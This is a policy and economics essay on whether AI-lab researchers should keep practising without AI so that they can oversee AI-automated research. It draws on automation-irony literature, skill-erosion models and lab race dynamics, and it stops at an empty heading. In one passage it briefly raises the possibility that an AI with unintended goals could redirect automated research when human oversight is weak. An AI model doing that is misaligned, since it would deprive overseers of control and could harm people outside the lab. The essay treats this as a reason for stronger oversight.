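# Unassisted practice in AI research: its cost, competition between labs, and who could require it

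## The dispute over practicing without AI

Unassisted practice means doing a task without AI or other automation in order to keep or build the skill. Airline pilots do it when they switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Programmers do it when they write code themselves even though a model would have written it faster. This practice has become disputed at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The labs' own models now write much of the code there and do a growing share of the research, and the people who used to do that work increasingly check it instead.

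The dispute is over whether researchers should spend working hours practicing without AI. Some regard those hours as wasted, since AI improves every few months and rival labs will not wait. Others reply that people cannot oversee research they can no longer do.

### What AI researchers do, and what AI now does

Suppose a researcher suspects that adding worked solutions to a model's training text would make it better at mathematics. Someone has to decide whether the question is worth the computing time, then design a comparison between two models that differ only in the added text, training each several times because a single run can mislead. Someone also has to write the code and spend days watching the runs for crashes. If the new model scores three points higher, the lab still has to rule out luck and check whether some of the test questions slipped into the training text before it can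 conclude that the worked solutions helped.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from the leading labs, government, universities and civil society. According to the report, labs usually split AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time, AI helped most with engineering. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But labs had also handed some judging to language models, which they used on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers.

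To show how far this has gone, people usually cite the share of Google's new code that AI writes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share was 25% in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Engineers still approve the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said they used to prompt a model and take what it suggested, but now supervise teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

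The number is only a rough guide to AI research because it covers all of Google's new code, whatever the product, and it may not apply to other companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. By October 2026, Pichai was saying that the percentage no longer meant much and that Google now tracked productivity and quality, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google*.

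AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's newest models, found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, though AI was taking over some components while people stayed involved. Labs differ, so this finding about Google's own work may not hold elsewhere.

For now, people still do much of the choosing and most of the approving. The approving is usually called oversight, which means checking, directing and, when necessary, stopping the work of AI systems. Toner and colleagues expect oversight to shrink as AI does more. Researchers already struggle to understand everything today's systems produce, and a more automated lab would probably produce less that people can read and leave them less time to read it.

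### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples mostly from industrial process plants and some from the cockpit. Engineers had automated the plants' routine control but kept an operator there for the rare times when the automatic system failed.

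Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for the rare failures they are kept on to handle. The designer automates every task he knows how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly waiting for trouble. Meanwhile, the operator's skill fades. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long stretch of watching a machine, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so the job then takes more skill than normal running did.

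Bainbridge made the same argument about knowledge, which is closer to research than hand control of a valve is. She held that people recall what they often use, and that the knowledge an operator needs to invent a response to a strange situation grows only through use and feedback on whether the response worked. Classroom teaching without exercises leaves people with material they half understand and soon forget. She also relayed a concern about the next generation of operators. Those minding automated plants in 1983 had mostly learned their trade by manual control, and the plants still depended on that skill, which their successors would not have. "Deskilling" means losing a skill because a machine now does the work, so the term fits the veterans but not successors who never acquired the skill.

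Watching is also not a substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cites experiments on attention in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who approves AI-written changes all afternoon is in a somewhat similar position, though the comparison is loose because each change gives her something new to read.

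She recommended that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or that employers pay for a simulator if that was impossible. She also saw that the automated systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the fewest chances to learn from failures. These are also the systems where practice looks least necessary to an employer.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies of operators and pilots and ran no experiment herself. A fair part of her paper is reasoning about how a job affects what a person is able to do, but that reasoning has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published three decades later, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

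### The case for practice and the case against it

The present-day argument for practice applies Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to office work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an essay from July 2026, argues that people build and keep the competence to oversee an AI system by doing the work that the system now does. Each improvement in the system takes over more of the task, which leaves the overseer a little less able to notice when the system is wrong. The essay asks the reader to imagine a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, writes none, and at some point stops noticing when a necessary clause is missing. The same can happen in research. A missing control experiment leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, so a reader who has not designed an experiment for two years may well overlook the omission.

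The essay concludes that employers should require regular work without AI rather than rely on each person's good intentions. A strict version of this would be a practice mandate, a binding rule that people in a job must regularly practice or demonstrate a skill. The essay's evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Its main figure is an error rate of about 55% among professional pilots in simulators, who overlooked problems that the automation had missed or followed its faulty prompts. These errors show people trusting a machine too much, which can happen even when their skills have not declined.

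Opponents argue first that researchers could use the hours more productively. A researcher who spends Friday afternoon debugging by hand gives up whatever she and several AI agents would have finished by evening, and that loss grows as models improve. The skill she maintains may also be one that nobody wants in two years. The World Economic Forum notes in its own essay that the best system solved under 5% of a set of real software problems in 2023, and that leading systems now solve well over 90% of a human-checked version of the set. One engineer told Anthropic (2025), in a study of its own staff, that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to the way it was.

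Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even those who dislike the consequences. A lab that sets aside one hour in twenty for practice without AI slows its own research but not its rivals'.

Opponents can also point out that programmers stopped writing machine code when better languages arrived, and hardly anyone thinks they should still practice it. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI tools as a similar step. The comparison is weaker than it looks. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, so a programmer can rely on it without reading its output. An AI model also chooses the method, and it can choose a bad one that runs without producing an error message.

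Both camps mostly accept the figures given so far, so those figures don't settle their dispute. The camps disagree about whether checking research takes the same skill as doing it, and about how much longer people will do the checking.

### What the practice is for

People disagree about practicing without AI partly because they have different purposes in mind. Practice might be meant to keep work going when AI is unavailable, to train newcomers, or to let people check what AI has done. An argument that practice isn't needed for one of these purposes may not apply to the others.

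*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) builds an economic model around cases where AI fails or is unavailable and an employer needs fallback skill, the human skill it keeps for those occasions. The model separates an AI system's capability, which is how good its output is when it works as intended, from its reliability, which is how often it works as intended. Reliability determines how often the employer needs fallback skill. A highly capable system that breaks down every week therefore needs more human backup than a mediocre one that never breaks down.

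This seems the weakest of the reasons to practice for AI research. An aircraft has to stay in the air while its crew works out what is wrong, but most experiments can wait a day for an outage to end. Bainbridge advised stopping when doing so is simple and little is lost. A lab that withdrew a model it no longer trusted would have a harder time, since it might be without the model for months and the older models might share the fault.

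Beginners need much more unassisted practice than experienced researchers. An occasional afternoon may keep an experienced researcher in form, but a beginner has to see many experiments go wrong before learning to recognize a suspicious result. Some institutions have rules meant to provide this practice. Singh and colleagues mention employers that require a minimum number of cases without AI before they grant access to it, and the oil company Shell, which has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they turn to AI. Such rules are much less of a burden than a ban on the tools, but they would do little for experienced researchers.

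Checking is the purpose that matters most in AI research, because a wrong result there may look correct. In the example of the worked solutions, a model that had seen the test questions during training would score higher, the code would run, and the write-up would read well. The lab might then build its next model on the mistake. Toner and colleagues raise the more speculative danger that an AI system that had acquired goals its developers did not intend could turn automated research toward those goals if human oversight were weak.

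A checker needs to know where to look for errors, but does not have to be fast or write better code than the model. Practice for that purpose might mean redoing an analysis from the raw data, hunting for errors that a colleague has planted, or committing to a judgment before asking the AI for one, which Singh and colleagues list among the procedures already in use. Bainbridge similarly recommended training operators on simulated faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not, but she warned against raising the failure rate of the live system, because operators would stop trusting it. The familiar comparison with pilots fits less well here, because pilots practice flying by hand so that they can take over the aircraft, whereas writing code by hand would not necessarily make anyone better at spotting a bad experiment.

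In 1983, Bainbridge identified a limit that no amount of practice removes. A plant installs automatic control because it makes better decisions than the operator, but the operator must then check those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote. She thought people could still judge in a general way whether the machine's decisions were acceptable. For them to follow the details, the machine would have to use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. For an AI lab, that means having AI do research more slowly and by plainer methods, which would add to the time lost to practice and might slow the lab more. Practice can help only with mistakes that researchers would miss because their skills had faded.

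## What an hour of practice costs and what it returns: economic models

Opponents of practice point to what a researcher could have produced in the same hours with AI, which economists call an opportunity cost.

Suppose AI multiplies a researcher's hourly output by k, and she spends a fraction f of her hours on real work without it. Her average hourly output is then (1 − f)k + f instead of k, so the lab loses a share f(1 − 1/k) of her output. The table shows this loss for f = 5%, or two hours in a 40-hour week. The values of k are illustrative rather than measured.

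| AI multiplies output by | Share of output lost | Weekly loss, in hours of unassisted work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 6 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 18 |

The share of output lost never exceeds f, because an hour of practice can at worst produce nothing. However good AI becomes, a lab that sets aside 5% of its hours loses at most 5% of its output, so it would need at most about 19 extra days to finish a year's work. The loss can still seem to grow without limit because the last column measures it in hours of work without AI. At k = 10, two hours of practice reduce output by as much as a researcher without AI would produce in 18 hours. For a lab worried about its rivals, the share is probably the more useful measure, since it determines how far the lab falls behind a competitor with the same tools.

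A lab loses more output when its researchers practice on exercises instead of real work. A researcher who hunts for errors that a colleague has planted produces nothing the lab can use, so the lab loses the full 5% whatever k is. This triples the loss at k = 1.5, but at k = 10 the loss only rises from 4.5% to 5%. As AI improves, a lab therefore gains less and less by insisting that people practice on real work, and it may as well pick whatever kind of practice teaches them most.

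All this assumes that output depends only on researchers' hours. The loss is smaller if AI agents keep running while the researcher practices, or if the lab is short of computing power rather than people. It could exceed 5% if colleagues have to wait for her approval.

Practice is worthwhile if it makes the researcher's remaining hours valuable enough to offset the output lost to it. At k = 4, the other 95% of the researcher's work would have to become about 4% more valuable. That is a small increase, but practice may not produce it. Economists have recently built several models relevant to whether it does.

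### Paying for a fallback

In the fallback model of Singh and colleagues, a firm operates over two periods, and in the simplest version its workers cannot leave for a rival. A worker's skill, s, is the share of a standard workload that she completes correctly on her own. The AI's capability, α, is the share it completes when it works, and π is the probability that it fails. The firm chooses the worker's engagement, h, from 0 to 1. Engagement includes reviewing and verifying as well as hands-on work, so it is broader than unassisted practice.

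The model mainly covers workers who are less skilled than the AI. While the AI is working, involving such a worker lowers output because she brings the result closer to her own level. When the AI fails, she does the whole task alone and output equals s.

Her skill changes from one period to the next through erosion and learning. Erosion equals γ(1 − h)(1 − π) times the gap between α and s, where γ is the speed at which people lose skill by leaving work to a functioning AI. Learning equals φhπ(1 − π) times the same gap, where φ is the speed at which engaged people learn. The product π(1 − π) builds in an assumption that people need both a working AI to learn from and occasional failures to practice on. Setting erosion equal to learning gives the engagement that just preserves skill:

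h = γ/(φπ + γ)

With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, this comes to 0.57 for an AI that fails 45% of the time and 0.92 for one that fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to practice on, so they must be involved in nearly everything to maintain their skills. This is an algebraic form of Bainbridge's point about reliable automation.

At the same time, the firm has less reason to pay for that involvement. In the second period, it has no later period to prepare for, so it leaves the work to the AI whenever the AI functions. Expected output is then (1 − π₂)α₂ + π₂s₂, where the subscript marks the second period. One more unit of skill adds π₂ units of output, so if the expected failure rate π₂ falls from 45% to 5%, skill is worth a ninth as much in production.

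The AI's future capability, α₂, appears only in the first part of that sum, which does not depend on the worker's skill, so α₂ does not affect the firm's decision. The value of a human fallback falls if the AI becomes more reliable, but does not change if the AI becomes much more capable and fails just as often. This corrects the common argument that people should stop practicing whatever AI now does better.

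The firm may also stop paying for engagement long before failures disappear. In Singh and colleagues' main numerical example, the AI fails 45% of the time in the first period. Putting their numbers into their formula shows that the firm pays for no engagement if it expects a failure rate of 10% or less in the second period. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the 10% is not a forecast. When the firm does pay, it aims only to keep workers skilled enough to serve as a fallback. It engages its least skilled workers most and lets the skills of its best workers decline as long as they stay above that level.

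Much of this depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures that happen to occur. Singh and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which some learning does not depend on failures. The engagement needed to preserve skill then stays below 1 even if the AI never fails. Simulators and planted errors have a similar effect in practice, since they let people face more failures than the live system produces.

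### Failures that nobody notices

Singh and colleagues' model describes AI outages better than it describes human oversight of AI. It counts an AI as having failed when it is unavailable or blocked, when its output fails validation, or when it meets an unusual case that needs a person. In each case, the firm knows it must call on someone. But an AI that scores well because it saw the test questions during training would count as a success.

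The firm in the model also counts only its own revenue and wages. If a lab released a dangerous AI model because its researchers had missed a flaw, much of the harm could fall on people outside the lab, which the firm would not count. Both omissions understate the value of practice for oversight, provided that practice helps people find errors.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much hidden errors could matter. Suppose a team with k = 4 produces 1,000 results a year, of which 20 are wrong with no obvious sign of error. Researchers in good practice catch 12 of these, and researchers who are out of practice catch 8. If the team spends 5% of its hours on practice, it produces about 38 fewer results and catches four more errors. Practice is worthwhile if the average missed error does more damage than nine or ten results are worth. A mislabeled chart does much less damage than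 that, but a mistake on which the lab builds its next model might do far more.

In this version, the AI's capability matters again because each hidden error can do more damage when a lab builds more on the AI's results. A more capable AI could therefore raise the value of a good checker even if it didn't make errors more often.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a person who decides how much effort to put in before learning whether the AI's help was any good. In one of its simplest cases, full output is worth 1 and producing it by hand takes effort equivalent to, say, 0.3. An unskilled person with an AI that works 69% of the time still does the whole job herself, since 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 is more than 0.69. If the AI improves to 75%, she is better off leaving everything to it, even though average output falls from 1 to 0.75.

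Better AI can also lower output when its reliability stays fixed and its good outputs improve. Aouad and colleagues show that this happens only where the extra return to effort falls at an accelerating rate, and that otherwise output rises. The fall also disappears if people can judge the AI's output perfectly after seeing it, because they then put in effort exactly where the AI has failed, but it remains if their judgment is imperfect.

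In their fullest version, this judgment depends on skill. Someone with no skill does no better than a coin toss at telling good output from bad, and accuracy rises with skill. Skilled people can then work harder than unskilled ones, because they can see where their work is needed. That effort maintains their skill, while people who cannot see the failures do less and learn less. Under some conditions, the workforce splits into a skilled group and an unskilled group, with few people in between.

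This model is closer to research oversight than the fallback model is, but Aouad and colleagues assume that skill at the work makes people better at checking it, which is one of the disputed points.

They also find a slower way that AI help can lower output. When AI helps more, people put in less effort and gradually become less skilled, and the loss of skill can outweigh the help. This happens only if skills fade quickly. They expect advanced or newly learned skills to fade faster than basic ones, which people hardly forget.

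### The augmentation trap

An employer who knows that AI erodes skill may still choose to let it happen. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who sets the share of a worker's activity that goes through AI. With that share written as u and skill as S, output is

(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

The first part is what the worker produces herself. In the second part, a is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, b is how much its value depends on the user's skill, and c reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. Over time, skill moves toward the worker's full potential multiplied by 1 − u, where u is the share of her work she does with AI, so someone who does half her work with AI ends up with half her potential skill.

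In one of their illustrations, b, c and full potential all equal 1, the discount rate is 10% a year, and the rate of learning and forgetting is 0.3 a year. If a is also 1, the best choice for the decision-maker is to put an eighth of the work through AI. Output jumps by 11% at first, then falls as skill fades. It drops below its starting level after about seven years and settles 1.6% below it. The decision-maker foresees all of this and still prefers this choice because the gains come first and the later loss is small, so telling managers about skill loss would not change such a decision.

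The same equation implies that small amounts of practice preserve little skill. A researcher who works without AI for 5% of her time, or about two hours a week, would end up with 5% of her potential skill. Keeping half would take half her time, which at k = 4 would reduce her output by 37.5%. Caosun and Aral assume this straight-line relation to keep the model solvable and do not estimate it from data. A few well-chosen exercises may preserve far more skill than their share of the week suggests. The equation also treats an hour of careful review like an hour of accepting whatever the AI produces, although Caosun and Aral cite a trial in which people who stayed mentally engaged lost less.

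The augmentation trap is a narrower case, in which AI leaves the worker worse off over her career than if nobody had adopted it. In this model, a worker who sets her own AI use cannot fall into the trap, since she could always refuse the tool. The trap can arise only when the decision belongs to someone else who either cares less about later years or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker outside the job. In the paper's example, a manager who expects to stay three years puts 26% of the work through AI, while a worker planning ten more years would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75% of her potential instead of 86%.

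*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the argument to a whole organization. A manager with a short horizon again makes the choice, but the organization bears the loss, which is a workforce that has stopped learning. Her choice is correct by the figures she has, because management accounts don't include the loss. An AI lab could be in this position if its leaders are judged on the next model and the need for skilled overseers comes later.

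Output figures cannot reveal the problem, since AI raises short-run output whenever the decision-maker adopts it. Caosun and Aral therefore recommend periodic assessments in which people work without AI. Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor, who worked on a related model of fading expertise, discuss the same problem in Tuck School of Business' *All Knowledge in Practice*, which advises employers to test whether their people can still spot errors. Such a test takes less time than regular practice, and a lab could use the results to decide how much practice it needs.

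Early warning is valuable because lost skill returns slowly. At the learning rate in Caosun and Aral's example, a person who gave up AI completely would need about 2.3 years to regain half of the skill she had lost, so a lab that discovered the loss during a crisis could not reverse it in time.

Beginners may fare worst. Caosun and Aral find that workers' skill levels can diverge permanently when AI helps weak workers much more than strong ones. In one example, a worker who starts below about a third of her potential comes to rely on AI completely and loses all her skill, while one who starts above that level uses it little and reaches her full potential. This supports letting newcomers learn the work before they get AI tools.

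*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) objects that skill changes in the model follow a fixed path, when many of the factors in adopting AI are random. It offers a more general model that also covers a firm preparing a reserve of workers. Caosun and Aral acknowledge larger gaps in their model. They assume that using AI always erodes skill and never builds any, so if a researcher loses fluency in a programming language but becomes better at designing systems, the model counts only the loss. They also hold the AI's quality fixed. As AI improves, a job can move into a range where handing over everything permanently raises output, even with no human skill left, and this may be true of routine coding.

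### A researcher tempted by AI

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker is safe if she controls her own AI use. She is no longer safe in Fudenberg and Levine's *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026), which assumes she has limited self-control. In their model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger reward in the next period. While she is unskilled, AI improves her chance of success at either project, but she can become skilled only by working without it.

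Turning down a quick reward lowers a person's utility. The loss grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff of what she chooses. AI raises the best immediate payoff, so being patient reduces her utility by more, even if she never uses AI.

Suppose a researcher succeeds half the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. A successful short project pays 1 immediately, a successful long one is worth 2 in today's terms, and the self-control cost is 1.5 times the square of the expected immediate payoff she gives up. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.5², or 0.625, which beats 0.5 for the short one. Once AI is available, the long project done alone is worth only 1 − 1.5 × 0.8², or 0.04, while the short one done alone is worth 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.3², or 0.365. Even if she cares enough about becoming skilled to avoid AI, she therefore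 switches from the long project to the short one. Fudenberg and Levine call this switch "reversal".

They find three other effects. In "blowing off", she hands the long project to AI and learns nothing from it. In "discouragement", she drops the long project and has AI do a short one. In "encouragement", AI makes staying unskilled so unappealing that she learns skills she would otherwise have done without, though she is worse off than she would be without AI. If she is impatient enough, she uses AI and never builds the skill.

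In the model, a lab does better to set rules for practice than to rely on researchers' good intentions. A researcher with an AI agent available has to spend effort resisting it the whole time she practices, which she avoids if her tools are turned off for the afternoon. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access for this reason.

Two assumptions limit how far the model's result applies to AI research. The reversal depends on the cost of self-control rising at an increasing rate as temptation grows, and it disappears if the cost rises at a constant rate. The model also assumes that skilled researchers do better without AI than with it. That is doubtful at a lab where experts work several times faster with AI, and a junior researcher there would have less to gain by becoming skilled without it.

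### How long practice has to pay back

Caosun and Aral's model gives a way to state precisely the objection that nobody will want the skill in a few years. In the case where AI helps everyone equally, an extra unit of skill is worth

1/(r + d)

where r is the yearly discount rate and d is the yearly rate of forgetting. The skill adds to output each year, but it fades at rate d, and the decision-maker gives later years less weight at rate r. With r = 0.1 and d = 0.3, a unit of skill is worth 2.5 years of the extra output it brings at first.

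Let x be the yearly chance that the skill stops being useful. Caosun and Aral do not include this, but it works like extra impatience, and the value becomes 1/(r + d + x). If the skill will last two more years on average, x is 0.5 and the value falls from 2.5 to 1.1. If it will last one year, the value is 0.7. In both cases the value falls by more than half, while the cost of practice stays near f.

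A skill becomes obsolete, in the sense that makes x large, when people no longer need it, either to do the task when AI fails or to check AI's work. As the fallback model showed, AI becoming better than people at the task is not enough. Fluency in one programming framework may lose its use within a year. The ability to tell whether an experiment answers its intended question will probably stay useful as long as people check research. A lab can accept the obsolescence argument for the first skill without accepting it for the second.

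The formula gives every year the same stakes, but a short period can matter more than others. If errors over the next two years could do twice the damage of errors in ordinary times, the value of skill would rise from 1.1 back to 2.2.

The prospect of a skill becoming obsolete weakens the case for training beginners more than the case for keeping experienced researchers in practice. At the learning rate in Caosun and Aral's example, a beginner working entirely without AI needs 2.3 years to reach half her potential. If the skill will probably be useless in two years, most of that effort will be wasted. An experienced researcher only has to maintain the skill. The firm in Singh and colleagues' model would instead engage its weakest people and let the skills of its best ones decline, because it wants only a passable fallback. A lab that wants its researchers to catch subtle errors, and expects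 to need them for only a few years, has more reason to spend practice hours on those who are already skilled.

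## Why a lab may not pay for practice alone: competition and mobile staff

Most of the models above describe a single employer, but an AI lab has rivals, which gain time while its researchers practice and may later hire them. If researchers who are out of practice miss a dangerous error, much of the harm may fall on people outside the lab. Any of these three problems can keep a lab from paying for practice that would be worth having, but they need different remedies.

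### How many days a lab loses

If researchers spend 5% of their hours on exercises, then after a year the lab is where an otherwise identical rival was 18 days earlier. If they instead practice by doing real work without AI, and AI would only have doubled their output, the loss is 2.5% and the lag is 9 days. The earlier figure of 19 days is slightly higher because it is the time the lab would need to make up the shortfall at its slower pace. These figures assume that practice improves nothing. A three-week training run wasted on a mistaken result would set the lab back further.

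The lag grows by the same amount each year, so how much it matters depends on how close the rival is. A lab three months ahead of a rival that never practices could give up 18 days a year for about five years before losing its lead, while a lab one week ahead would lose it in under five months. If AI speeds up AI research, the lag stays at 18 days a year as long as each lab's pace depends only on its own progress so far. But the rival achieves more in those 18 days.

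### When two labs would both gain from practice

A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain if all made a sacrifice, but each does better by not making it. Competition does not always create one. In an example with invented numbers, each of two labs gives up output worth 5 if it practices. A lab that practices while its rival does not loses another 2 to the rival by falling behind. Each lab's practice spares the other damage worth 2, since a scandal at one lab can drive customers away from both. The table shows how the results, measured relative to neither lab practicing, change with a lab's gain from its own practice.

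| A lab's gain from its own practice | Both practice: result for each | Only one practices: its result | Only one practices: its rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| 4 | +1 | −3 | +4 |
| 8 | +5 | +1 | +4 |

With a gain of 4, the labs have a collective action problem. Both would be better off if both practiced, but each does better by skipping practice whatever the other does. With a gain of 8, each lab practices without any agreement, because catching the errors is worth more to it than the output and position it loses. With a gain of 2, the labs would not practice even if they could make a binding deal, because practicing would leave both worse off.

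Call the gain b, the cost c, the loss from falling behind r and the benefit to the rival e. The labs have a collective action problem when

c − e < b < c + r

which here means a gain between 3 and 7. If 18 days hardly matter, r is close to zero and the upper limit falls to 5. The race for time can therefore explain why a lab skips practice only when practice would pay for itself but for the lost position. A lab that thinks practice is nearly worthless would skip it without any rivals at all.

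### A race with one winner

A lab loses most by falling behind when coming second is worth little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so full precautions lower its score by one point. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

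Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The e stands for "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also adds a risk of ε in the races it would have won anyway, which for n equal teams is one race in n. The gain and the added risk balance when

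s = μ/(en)

and teams take full precautions once μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the figure is 80%. If μ is 2 instead, two teams take every precaution, because differences in capability now count for more than anything they could gain by skimping. Halving the enmity has the same effect.

In this example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so the leader takes the fewest precautions when the second team is close behind.

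In the model, how tempting a precaution is to drop depends on how much risk it removes for each point it loses the lab. Full precautions lose a lab one point and remove all the risk. A precaution that loses it a twentieth of a point and removes a twentieth of the risk is just as tempting to drop, even though the sacrifice is smaller. Labs in such a race would keep up practice only if it caught a good many dangerous errors for the time it took.

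Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race, in which losing by a day is as bad as losing by a year. Labs today release one model after another, and customers can use several of them, so a lab that is 18 days late loses some sales but can still win the next round. The single-race assumption fits better if the first lab to automate its research will permanently pull ahead of the rest. People who expect that have the most reason to worry about both an 18-day delay and errors that nobody catches.

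### Skills that leave with the staff

Many of the skills a researcher practices are general, meaning they are worth as much to a rival employer as to the one that paid for the practice. Someone who can spot a bad experiment at one lab can probably spot one at another.

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) explained why employers in a competitive labor market don't pay for general training. Such training makes a worker more productive at any firm, so other firms would offer her more, and her employer has to raise her pay by the full value of that gain to keep her. The employer earns nothing on the training. The worker gains from it, so she pays for it by accepting a lower wage while she trains. Becker counted the output lost during training as part of its cost. A researcher who could produce work worth 100 this year but gives up 5 of it to practice would earn 95.

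In Becker's perfect market, the training still takes place. This argument settles only who pays for it, though people often cite it to show that firms train too little. The problem for unassisted practice is that a rival might not pay more for the skill. If labs judge researchers by what they produce with AI, a researcher who takes a pay cut to maintain her unassisted skills may never earn it back.

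If researchers don't pay for the practice, staff who leave can create a collective action problem where there was none. The lab in the table that gains 8 from its own practice would practice whether or not its rival did. If half of that gain leaves with people who join the rival, the lab's own gain falls to 4 and the benefit to the rival rises from 2 to 6. If both labs practice and exchange staff in this way, each is still 5 better off than if neither practiced, but a lab that practices alone now loses 3.

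Employers do sometimes pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, point to German apprenticeships, in which outside boards examine apprentices on general skills and a large firm still bore a net cost of more than 7,500 marks a year per apprentice. They argue that this happens because pay often rises less than productivity as workers gain skill. The employer gains from training only if skilled workers would lose more by leaving than unskilled workers would. If all workers would lose the same amount, the employer makes the same profit on skilled and unskilled workers, so it gains nothing by training them.

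In the version of their model where workers cannot pay for training through lower wages, training adds this much to the firm's profit before its cost:

(1 − β)(1 − q)(F − V)

F is the increase in the worker's output, V is the increase in what she could earn elsewhere, β is her share of the surplus from staying, and q is the chance that she and the firm separate for unrelated reasons. Suppose practice costs a lab 5 and later adds 10 to a researcher's output (F) but only 2 to her outside pay (V). With β = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the lab gains 5.76 before subtracting the cost, so it pays for the practice. If half of its researchers leave (q = 0.5), the gain falls to 3.2 and the lab does not pay. If outside pay also rises by 10, the gain is zero however few researchers leave.

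Two of the reasons Acemoglu and Pischke give for such a gap in pay could apply to AI labs. First, rivals may be unable to see the skill. They can read a researcher's papers, but they cannot easily find out how many errors she caught in unpublished work. Hidden ability makes an employer more willing to train, but only if training helps able people more than others. Second, general skill may be worth more when combined with knowledge useful at only one firm. A researcher who knows how her lab collected its training data will get more from a general skill at spotting contaminated tests there than elsewhere.

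Even then, Acemoglu and Pischke find that firms generally train less than would be best overall, because some of the benefit goes to future employers. A later reply, *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, argues that a gap between pay and productivity makes firms more willing to pay for training but is not necessary. A lab is therefore most likely to pay when its staff stay for years and rivals cannot see the skill. If staff moved often between labs and got offers that matched what each person could do, the lab would be closer to Becker's case.

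### When practice attracts staff

Mobile staff can also make a lab offer more practice. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm to their fallback model and let workers choose between the two. Both firms pay the same market wage, which rises with skill, so workers choose based on how much skill they would build at each firm and on personal taste. A firm that involves its workers more earns less from each worker now but attracts more workers.

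If workers choose where to work mostly by personal taste, the result resembles the usual reading of Becker. Each firm involves its workers no more than a firm without rivals would, and usually less, because the other firm can hire workers after they are trained. If workers respond strongly to the chance to build skill, a firm may involve them even in the last period, when a firm without rivals would leave everything to the AI.

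This competition favors workers whose skill is just below the AI's, because involving them reduces the firm's output only slightly and the market pays the most for any skill they add. A single firm would instead focus on its weakest workers. When firms compete for staff, the AI's capability also affects how much they involve workers. Better AI output widens the gap from which workers learn, so the firms involve them more.

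The two firms can also end up with different policies. In one numerical example, the first firm involves its workers fully, which builds their skill, and the second doesn't involve its workers at all. The second firm earns 7.732 per worker, about 3.6% more than the first firm's 7.465, because it can later hire people the first has trained. This differs somewhat from the collective action problem in the table because each firm would rather build skill alone than have neither do it. Some practice therefore takes place, but either firm could be the one that pays for it. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so it shows that such a split is possible but is little evidence of how likely it is at an AI lab.

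The assumption that firms pay the same wage looks doubtful for labs that can make individual offers. Singh and colleagues report that their main results held in a numerical study where firms could also pay bonuses. I am less sure of the assumption that the market pays more for skill at working without AI. If researchers think nobody will pay for that skill in two years, they won't want the practice afternoon a lab offers them.

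### Harm to people outside the labs

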